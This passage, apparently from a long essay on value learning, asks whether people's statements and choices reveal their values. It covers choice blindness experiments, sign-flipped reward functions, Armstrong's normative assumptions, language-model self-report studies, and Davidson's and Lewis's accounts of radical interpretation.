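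Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to separate noticing a switch from reporting it. In two experiments, one with colour photographs and one with faces, they switched eight photographs per person, recorded what people said, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, they explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

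| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 23 |
| Switches | 328 | 184 |
| Mentioned at once | 56% | 60% |
| Not mentioned, but picked out afterwards | 35% | 11% |
| Neither | 7% | 26% |

(Unclear remarks make up the rest.)

The rates in the first row of percentages are much higher than in the other studies, partly because people became more likely to mention the switches as they continued. Only 10 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the first switch, although 31 later identified it. Ten people never mentioned a switch, yet they later identified as many as the others. Nine of those ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen.

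The memory test measures noticing imperfectly. Someone who missed a switch could still work it out from the sheet, by seeing which picture they preferred and remembering that they had talked about the other one, which would make people seem more observant than they were. With faces, the test probably underestimates noticing, because participants later picked out only 53 per cent of the switches they had mentioned. If they remembered the switches they noticed silently about as well, they noticed roughly half of all the switches they did not mention.

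Pupil measurements support the idea that people noticed the switches. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more after switches than after correct pictures, even when the participants said nothing. An earlier study also found wider pupils, but its researchers attributed them to mental effort without awareness. In the face experiment, pupils widened even for switches that people neither mentioned nor later identified. They may have noticed these switches and forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted to something they never became aware of. So some choice blindness may be real, though it seems much less common than the 2005 figures suggested.

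The distinction matters to an observer because the two explanations involve different failed assumptions. A participant who believes she chose the second face is trying to tell the truth but failing, so the true-statement assumption fails while the honest-intent assumption holds. A participant who notices the switch and plays along isn't trying to tell the truth, so the honest-intent assumption fails as well. An observer could reduce the first kind of error by reminding people what they chose, but for the second it would be more useful to make clear that they are free to object.

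Choice blindness also seems weakest where people have clear preferences. In the experiments by Grassi and colleagues, people were more likely to mention a switch when they had been confident in their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the switches, and another in which people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. A person who is nearly indifferent between two strangers' faces has little preference to misreport. In the photograph experiment, participants had to guess which picture judges had rated more beautiful, so they may not have chosen the one they preferred.

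### The assumption these studies share

All this research tests people's statements against their choices. That makes sense for finding out whether people know what they chose and how they chose it. But an observer who concludes that the statements describe people's values accurately must also assume that the choices reflect those values.

In the study by Morris and colleagues, this assumption is part of the formula. They fitted six models, one for each permitted combination of shortcuts, and all six used the logit rule with a noise parameter β that had to be positive. If β had been required to be negative, the models would have fitted the same choices equally well with the sign of every weight reversed, as with the woman's lunch orders. The average correlation for homes would have become −0.80, and the researchers would have concluded that people are systematically wrong about what they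 want. Nobody would accept that conclusion, but the 100 choices and the nine reported weights don't rule it out.

Even in less extreme cases, the standard can penalise the statements an observer most needs. If a researcher asks the woman in the café how much she cared about sleep when she ordered her evening coffee, she might truthfully answer "not much". That would match the weight fitted to her choices, but the weight understates how much she values sleep. If she misunderstood the question and said how much sleep really matters to her, her answer would be more useful to an assistant, but the researcher would score it as a mistake.

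Morris and colleagues regard their correlations as lower bounds on how accurately people report the way they choose, because an imperfect model of those choices adds noise that makes accurate reports look worse. This is right if the model's errors are unrelated to what people say. But the correlations are not lower bounds on how well people know their values, because a fault shared by words and choices would go undetected here too. The researchers also asked participants which strategies a person *should* use to make such choices, which comes closer to separating how people choose from how they would like to choose, but they did not analyse those answers in the paper.

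### Language models with known preferences

Researchers can approximately set the weights a language model gives to the attributes of each option, then check whether the model reports them. Nobody can do this with a person. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) taught models to decide using particular weights by *fine-tuning* them, which means training existing models further on chosen examples. They then asked the models what weights they were using. Because the researchers had chosen the weights, they could check the answers without first fitting weights to the models' choices.

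The models' answers were accurate, and further training on this task made them more accurate. The improvement carried over, at least to some degree, to decisions the models had not learned through fine-tuning. In those cases there are no installed weights to compare the answers with, so they presumably have to be checked against the models' choices, as people's answers are.

In a related experiment on general tendencies, Betley, Bao and colleagues (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options over safe ones, without describing the behaviour in words. When asked about themselves, the models described the tendency they had learned. This ability is usually called behavioural self-awareness, as in the title of a later paper, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

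A model might describe itself correctly only because the training examples make the right answer obvious. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using other models much as the human study used observers. The researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too. This suggests that a model's self-descriptions can depend on something inside it that a record of its behaviour doesn't reveal.

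Even here, the researchers know a model's values only in a limited sense. They know which rule generated the training choices, but weights with the opposite signs, combined with a planner that picks the lowest-scoring option, would produce the same choices. The researchers still have to decide to call the weights in their rule the model's preferences.

### When nobody has installed the preferences

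Most of the preferences a language model expresses come from its general training, so there is no list of correct weights for them, and researchers have to compare the model's statements with its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions about specific, detailed situations. Both are text by this definition, and a model can produce the two kinds in different ways.

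In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) investigated whether the welfare of an AI system, if it has any, can be measured. Their first experiment compared stated preferences with something more like behaviour. Models stated their preferences, then moved around a virtual environment where they could choose between alternatives. The statements generally correlated well with the choices. In a second experiment, perturbing the models generally changed their responses, but the changes were not simply random, and some more specific kinds of consistency remained.

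A close match between words and choices in one setting doesn't require a stable preference. A passing feature of the prompt could influence both what a model says and what it chooses, much as a person's mood could influence both what they say and what they order. To find out whether the match reflects anything lasting, researchers have to change the conditions and see whether the words and choices stay the same. The models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more stable.

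Several of the systems that infer goals from speech and action use a language model to interpret a person's preferences, so inconsistency in the model's judgements is a practical problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that turn a description of someone's preferences into numerical judgements. The judgements showed large and statistically significant inconsistencies depending on which model the researchers used and how they asked, for example whether they asked about one item or a pair of offers. An observer who relies on such a model therefore has to consider both how well the person's words reflect their values and how well the model's numbers reflect those words.

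The paper recommends checking a model's consistency on the items in question before relying on its numbers, but doesn't conclude that such judgements are useless. It points out that people are inconsistent too, since the wording of a question changes what they say they would pay. A designer needs to know whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. To find out, someone would have to ask the people who supplied the descriptions the same questions.

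### Why the results don't carry over to people

The experiments with installed preferences show that a system trained only on choices can come to describe the weights behind them, and that researchers can improve the descriptions through training if they have the correct answers. Researchers also have those answers when they assign people a reward function in a game, as Lin and colleagues did with their flight bookings. But nobody has the correct answers for what people value in their own lives, so researchers can't train people's descriptions of those values or measure their errors in this way.

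There is also little reason to expect people and language models to describe their preferences equally accurately. People learn to talk about their wants over many years, from others who can see only their behaviour, and they often have an audience to please. A language model learns to talk about preferences from an enormous amount of human writing, then learns its installed preference weights in a short period of training on clean examples. If models report these weights well, that is evidence about what this kind of training produces, and it would be unsafe to apply it to people. It would be equally unsafe to conclude from the human results that models know their own preferences.

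The most important difference is that a person's choices can conflict with their values. A model fine-tuned to choose by certain weights isn't meant to have any weakness of will, so the weights it should report are the ones it acts on. The test therefore can't show whether the model's words would follow its values or its choices if the two differed, which is what an observer wants to know about the smoker.

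Researchers could build a closer analogue by training a model to have a fault as well as a set of weights. They might train it on the choices of someone who cares about sleep but gives it only a quarter of its full weight in the evening, then ask the model how much sleep matters. If it gave the full weight, its answer would reveal a value that its evening choices hide. But its daytime choices might already show the full weight, so the researchers would need to check whether the model was simply describing those. The evening choices would also count as mistakes only because the researchers had decided so when they wrote the training examples. If other researchers used the same choices but regarded the low evening weight as a genuine preference, they would get the same model and the same answer.

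## Why must the link between speech and values be assumed?

To find out how often contented smokers falsely claim that they want to quit, an observer needs some cases in which they already know whether the speaker was sincere. Every known way of identifying those cases relies on further statements, or on an assumption about how words, actions or brain states are connected with values.

### The regress of sincerity tests

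Suppose the smoker's sister asks him whether he meant it when he said he wants to quit, and he says yes. If he first said it to please her, he is probably saying yes for the same reason. As we saw, a program trained on labelled lies wouldn't help her, because the labels are statements too.

Armstrong suggests in *Normative assumptions* that an observer could ask *meta-questions*, or questions about when people's statements are genuine. We might ask smokers whether people who tell a relative they want to quit usually mean it, and whether people who tell a stranger do. If we assume the answers are correct, we get a more detailed rule for interpreting particular remarks. This rule may well be an improvement, since a contented smoker has less reason to mislead us when the question isn't about him. People are also partly blind to their own biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, so smokers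 may judge other smokers better than themselves. But if we doubt their answers, we can only ask more questions about those answers.

Evidence other than words has the same difficulty. The savings contract helps identify which smokers want to quit, but only if people sign it competently. Armstrong also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body, but to learn what those signs are, researchers would first need people whose regret they knew was genuine.

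At some point, therefore, the observer has to make a normative assumption. The observer can add it to the calculation in two equivalent ways. Suppose the observer considers the sensible account of the woman in the café and its sign flip equally probable. Both predict that she will say "I prefer tea", so hearing her say it leaves the odds even. The observer can add a rule that her saying it makes any account on which it is true a thousand times more probable, or can make that account that much more probable from the start. Either way, the factor of a thousand comes from the observer, not from anything she did.

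Simple rules of this kind need exceptions. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined a disorder that makes a person regret every choice, so that their regret would be no evidence of what they prefer. Armstrong warned that if we relied on regret alone, we might build a machine that only minimises regret. Such a machine might succeed by keeping the smoker from ever thinking about his choices.

### Definition or evidence

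Because nobody can deduce a normative assumption from observation, Armstrong regards the assumption as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a method for discovering one that already existed. We can still judge whether the definition is a good one. In *Normative assumptions*, he applies this test to a procedure that collects a great many statements about values, together with people's statements about those statements, and uses machine learning to find the pattern. He asks whether we would be comfortable accepting the result as the definition of human values. He thinks the procedure would be of some use but would probably have "some hideous edge case failures".

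A reader objected that Armstrong had taken moral anti-realism for granted, and that a realist could accept the rest of his argument. A realist would say that the smoker either wants to quit or doesn't, whatever rule we use to interpret him. His remark is then fallible evidence of what he wants. The assumption that such remarks are true is a hypothesis that could be false, even if nothing he did could refute it.

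The realist is right that a claim doesn't become a definition just because nobody can check it. The woman's order on some morning ten years ago may have left no trace, but we can't settle what it was by choosing a definition. Still, a witness could have seen that order, while even someone who knew her entire policy could not see which reward function is hers. The realist still has to explain what makes one reward function hers rather than another.

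Armstrong's view has its own difficulty. If the procedure defined human values, whatever it produced in unusual cases would be human values, and there would be nothing hideous about it. He can call the result a failure only by appealing to a judgement that the procedure didn't capture. He could reply that this judgement belongs in the definition too, but then we are still trying to find the definition, which is close to what the realist believed.

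The answer may also depend on what kind of value we mean. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. If so, the smoker may have had no settled preference about quitting until his sister raised the subject, and his answer may partly have created the preference it expressed. A realist could accept this and look for the facts in his reasons instead, such as how much he cares about his health.

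### A lie detector trained on facts

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong proposes a way to stop the regress. Researchers would train a program to detect lies about factual matters, such as where someone was last night. They could check these facts without asking anyone's opinion, so they would not need people to label the training examples. They would then use the program to identify lies in a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences.

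Using signs of lying to infer a person's values requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts. Armstrong at first finds it puzzling that people give themselves away when they claim values they don't have, since nobody could check the claim even in principle. His explanation is that people have a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts to them, so lying about them triggers the same grimaces and hesitations as lying about anything else.

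A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this resemblance. In the case where nine in ten contented smokers say they want to quit, the smoker's remark and his cigarette together left a 0.42 probability that he really wants to quit. Suppose a detector accepts 90 per cent of sincere statements, and it accepts his.

| What happens when contented smokers say they want to quit | Share of their claims the detector accepts | Probability that he wants to quit |
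|---|---|---|
| They lie, and the detector works as well as it does on facts | 20% | 0.77 |
| They lie, but the detector works less well on values | 50% | 0.57 |
| They sincerely believe what they say | 90% | 0.42 |

Researchers can measure how many factual lies the detector misses, but to do the same for lies about values they would need a list of those lies, which they don't have. So they can't tell whether the first or the second row applies.

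The last row is more worrying. A commenter under Armstrong's post said that in most cases he had seen, people who claimed values they obviously lacked weren't lying. They believed that they were kind or loved animals, and unconsciously ignored the times they had behaved otherwise. A lie detector would not flag any of their statements. At best it tests the honest-intent assumption, and an observer still needs a reason to think that what people sincerely say about themselves is true.

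Armstrong has a possible answer, because he holds that we define people's values by their models of themselves. On that definition, a man who sincerely believes that he cares about animals does care about them, and the detector correctly accepted his statement. But this would be true even if he had never gone to any trouble for an animal. Most people would rather say that such a man is wrong about himself, which suggests that the ordinary idea of a value includes more than a sincere self-description.

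Even a sincere and accurate statement may be of little use. Another commenter thought that "I value animals" was nearly worthless, and that "I value animals more than economic growth" was more informative. An assistant usually has to choose between things a person values, so it needs statements that compare them.

### Looking inside the head

If a person's words and choices can't show what they value, perhaps the process that produces them can. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this idea with their example of Alice, a poker player who calls a bet either to win money or to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table include a third king and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, one of the 990 hands he could have. But he has been playing very confidently.

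They write a short program for each motive. Reading Alice's program would reveal which motive she had, but only if a variable named "probability of winning" really stands for her probability of winning.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* shows how a variable's name could mislead. Suppose Alice's program converts Bob's manner into a number, which is low when he looks confident, and folds when the number is low. If the number is her estimate of her chance of winning, she folds to save her money. But perhaps she thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer. Then a low number means she expects to win, and she folds because she wants to lose. The program is the same in both cases, and only the meaning of the number differs.

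Armstrong suggests that we would have better grounds for treating the number as an estimate of Alice's chances if it moved in the right direction whenever Bob revealed his cards, or if it also rose when her own cards were better. This assumes that a person's beliefs are the parts of the process that experience brings closer to the facts. That seems a sensible rule, and it is much more specific than assuming that people are rational.

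It still has exceptions, because people can be bad at learning. Armstrong's example comes from the word game Codenames. Bob wants Alice to choose "Dolphin" from four words, and gives her the clue "Aquatic". Her program uses a map of Bob's associations to pick the word closest to the clue, which is "New York", a city on the coast. Each time she learns the right answer, her map gets worse. She may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or trying to lose with a map of what Bob doesn't mean. Armstrong would favour the first reading if the map belonged to a larger model that she used whenever she saw Bob or thought about him. He believes that when a process is complicated enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few readings of it make sense.

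Brain scans could supply some of these connections, since they can partly show how the brain handles a particular concept or image. But an observer who found the part of the woman's brain that responds to coffee would still have to work out whether it makes her want coffee or want to avoid it. If the observer decides this by watching whether she drinks coffee, they are again assuming that she acts on her wants.

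*Figuring out what Alice wants* concedes that the doubt about what she wants doesn't really last beyond that one hand. We could resolve it without looking inside her head, for instance by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. If she folded a hand that she knew would win, we would conclude that she wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but add that people who judge one another this way are already making a huge number of normative assumptions.

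Examining the woman's brain helps most with the indifferent planner, a possibility that no statement about her values could rule out. An observer who could identify those values in her brain might be able to see whether they affected her actions.

### Interpreting beliefs, desires and words together

So far we have assumed that we understand what a person's sentences mean. Davidson also drops this assumption in an essay first published in 1980 and collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He asks how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings without starting from any of them. The woman's order depends on what she wants and what she expects to happen. Whether she accepts a sentence depends on what she believes and what the sentence means. So the interpreter can't fully work out any one of the three before the others.

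Davidson starts from a single attitude, wanting one sentence to be true rather than another. An interpreter could in principle know that a speaker has this attitude towards two sentences without understanding either of them.

The first step is to find the logical words. Compared with a sentence that is true whatever happens, a rational person can't welcome both a sentence and its denial. An expression that never turns one welcome sentence into another, or one unwelcome sentence into another, therefore behaves like "not". (Davidson's actual proof identifies "not both", from which one can define "not", "and", "or" and the rest.)

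The next step uses a result by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey to find how strongly she believes each sentence. Write D(s) for how desirable she finds the truth of s, with zero for a sentence that is bound to be true. Then

P(s) = 1 / (1 − D(s)/D(not s)).

Suppose "The café has tea tonight" has a desirability of 3 for her and its denial has −1. The formula gives the sentence a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. The good and bad possibilities must balance at zero, and the good news is three times as good as the bad news is bad, so she must think the good news is only a third as likely as the bad news.

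Finally, the interpreter watches what makes a speaker's beliefs change. If she becomes confident of "The coffee is ready" whenever the coffee is ready, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready. Sentences about less visible things get their meaning from what she treats as evidence for them.

The method can't detect whether the interpreter has the basic attitude backwards, recording that the speaker would rather have one sentence true whenever she would rather have the other. This follows from the formula, though Davidson doesn't make the point. All the desirabilities change sign, but the ratio in the formula stays the same, and so do all the beliefs the interpreter attributes to the speaker. The test for logical words still works, because it works the same way for welcome and unwelcome sentences. The interpreter therefore translates "The coffee is ready" correctly but attributes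 to the speaker the exact opposite of her values.

Her saying "I prefer tea" would not fix this, because the interpreter could translate "prefer" as "dislike more" and her statement would be true again. When we used that sentence to rule out the sign-flipped pair, we relied on already knowing what "prefer" means.

Davidson thought that an interpreter who misidentified the basic attitude would get nothing intelligible. In this case the mathematics would still work, but the woman would be unintelligible, because she would spend her life working against her own wishes. Davidson would reject that picture because he holds that great or obvious departures from rationality undermine our grounds for crediting someone with beliefs and desires at all. This is a normative assumption, and he openly acknowledges that his theory depends on norms of rationality.

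### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives a fuller list of such norms. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what causes what inside him, and have to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts could determine the rest, not to offer a practical method, and he proposes six constraints.

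- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what we would in his place, allowing for his different evidence and upbringing.
- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action has the highest expected value of those open to him.
- **Truthfulness.** He follows a convention of truthfulness, so that, for example, he wants to use the sentence for "There is a lion here" only if there is one, and thinks other speakers want the same.
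- **Generativity.** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation.** The sentences he is disposed to utter normally express his beliefs, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.
- **Triangle.** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

The true-statement assumption combines several of these principles. Suppose Karl says "I prefer tea". Truthfulness and Generativity help to fix what the sentence means, and Manifestation implies that he believes he prefers tea. To conclude that he does prefer it, we must also assume that his beliefs about his own preferences are true. That assumption has to come mainly from Charity, since we would expect to know our own preferences in his place. Charity leaves room for self-deception, because it allows for mistakes that we would have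 made with his history. Truthfulness, which concerns what Karl wants to do with his sentences, is close to the honest-intent assumption.

Lewis thought Manifestation should have a companion constraint that connects Karl's desires directly with what he says, but he didn't see quite how to state it. Such a constraint would come closest to the true-statement assumption.

For the woman in the café, the constraints deal with the degenerate explanations quite differently. The table assumes that her words have their usual meanings and that she knows her own values.

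| Explanation | Does she order what is best by her own values? | Does she want what we would want? | Does she want to speak truly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | Not in the evening | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Yes, since everything ties | No | No |
| Greedy planner, R_π | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | Never | No | No |
| Sign-flipped sensible pair | Only in the evening | No | Yes, but she fails |

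Rationalization alone would favour the zero reward and the greedy pair over the sensible one. The main reason to prefer the sensible pair is Charity, the assumption that she is like us. That assumption is reasonable for someone who orders coffee too late in the day, but it becomes riskier as the person's background and way of life get further from the interpreter's.

The sensible pair breaks the Rationalization constraint every evening. Lewis allows this, since he requires an interpretation to fit the constraints only more or less. But an interpreter who gives Rationalization more weight than Charity could conclude that she values the evening coffee more than her sleep. Lewis concedes that different compromises between the constraints may give different interpretations, and suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. The smoker seems to be another. The constraints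 easily rule out explanations that no one believed, but they are least decisive about ordinary weakness of will.

### Whose definition is it?

Lewis agrees with Armstrong that the link between behaviour and values is partly a matter of definition, because nothing counts as a person's desires unless it more or less fits the constraints. He treats it as an empirical claim that almost every human being has beliefs and desires that fit them, though one so well confirmed that we never think about it. But he doesn't think a designer may choose the definition. He holds that everyone shares the concept of desire, and that the principles defining it have to be platitudes of common sense. Anyone who added specialist scientific findings to those principles would be defining a different concept.

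In the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind and not in isolation. He used the example of a mass-produced calculator in which a certain electrical state means that a certain number is in register 17. If a factory fault stops the state from having its usual effects in one calculator, the state still means the same thing, because that is what it means in calculators of this type. Similarly, a man who lights a cigarette every day may be in the state that leads most people who are in it to give up smoking. If so, he wants to quit, even though the state doesn't have its usual effect in him.

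This partly satisfies the realist. The smoker can be wrong about his own desires, and so can an observer who studies only him, because the correct interpretation depends on people in general. The view also excludes the indifferent planner if we apply it to everyone, since a state that never influenced anyone's behaviour would not be a desire. But the best overall scheme is, in Lewis's words, "ipso facto correct", so there is no further fact about desires that it could get wrong. If several schemes tie for best, Karl's desires are indeterminate wherever the schemes disagree, and we could credit him only with the desires they agree on.

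Lewis wrote that if someone proved that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every known constraint perfectly, this would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem fits this view rather well, since they and Lewis would both conclude from it that interpreters must be using more than behaviour and simplicity.

### Choosing an assumption

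People agree about many cases, which is some reason to adopt the assumptions they seem to share. For example, almost everyone thinks an irrelevant number should not affect what a buyer will pay. Armstrong suggests in *Using lying to detect human values* that people interpret others with the same model they use for themselves, and that they agree because these models are broadly similar from person to person.

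On Lewis's view this agreement is part of what makes the judgements correct. A realist would give it less weight, because people who share a way of thinking can share its mistakes. Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's essays describes a reply to that worry. We could call an interpretation subjective for relying on the interpreter's own values if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like, but we don't.

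The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, about a well-known puzzle over choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. An observer who relies on human agreement has to decide whom to ask, and whether to ask them before or after they hear the arguments.

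Correct predictions are weaker evidence of what a person wants than they appear. Judgements about what people want often help us predict what they will do. If the sister is right that her brother wants to quit, she can guess that he will avoid the friends he smokes with, which she couldn't learn from a greedy account built only from what she has seen him do. But the sign flip of her account makes the same predictions, so no number of correct guesses could show that he wants to quit rather than the opposite. In the maze experiments, the network that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about the rewards.

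Prediction can help more if we first assume that people make only certain kinds of mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without such limits, we cannot be sure that a machine has learned human biases accurately. They favour *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power, as a common explanation of many biases. This idea would count heavily against modelling a person as a planner that carefully finds the worst action, since finding the worst takes as much effort as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann are doubtful. They think we might be able to redefine many biases as optimal for the surroundings in which people evolved, but that this would be extremely hard in practice and would wrongly assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

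We might also prefer assumptions that give a person the same values in different contexts. If the smoker wants to quit according to what he tells his sister but not according to what he tells his friends, at least one of those readings is wrong. But it isn't inconsistent to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch. Armstrong concludes in *Normative assumptions* that judging rationality is mostly a matter of judging which differences between situations shouldn't matter. A random number, for example, shouldn't affect how much someone thinks a thing is worth, though the time of day can affect what they want to eat. So stability is a useful test only after we have decided which contexts are alike, and that decision is another normative assumption.

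### When context matters, simplicity helps less

Context also weakens the argument from simplicity. In the example of the man who receives a gift, simplicity counted against a planner that is competent in action and perverse in speech, because a program for it needs an extra rule to distinguish action from speech. That argument compared this planner with an account on which the man's statements about the gift are always true.

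Nobody's statements are always true. *Normative assumptions* lists some things we would want to know about the man, such as whether he is speaking privately, whether a beloved but formal relative has just given him the present, and whether he is even talking about that gift. To allow for such cases, the sensible account needs its own long rule about when to believe him. It is then no longer much shorter than its rival, and we are back to the problem of telling complicated biases from real values. Armstrong doesn't think this is hopeless, because assuming that stated regret is often correct still helps somewhat when combined with simplicity. But he thinks we would need to understand regret far better to make much more progress.

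He suggests making the rule more manageable by first teaching a machine to recognise the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, rather than giving it a mass of human answers and letting it find its own categories. It would then use those emotions and stories to interpret the answers and ask its own questions. For example, people treat a preference connected with shame or honour as part of who they are, and tend to dismiss a small isolated preference as a quirk. A machine that began with these categories might make similar distinctions.

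This is still people answering questions, because people have to label the emotions. Armstrong accepts that objection ("of course it is") but replies that everything we train a machine on is a human answer of some sort, and some ways of collecting answers work better than others. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a method without assumptions. No other subject has such a method either, as Kokotajlo's comparison with physics illustrates.

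Davidson makes the same point about measuring length. When we say that one stick is twice as long as another, we assume that if a first stick is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. But he thinks standards of rationality are harder to check than this assumption, which a single clear exception would disprove. People don't fully agree on those standards outside logic and decision theory, and we can't compare ours with someone else's without using our own. If we have the wrong standard for deciding when to believe the smoker, the mistake may never show up in anything he does.
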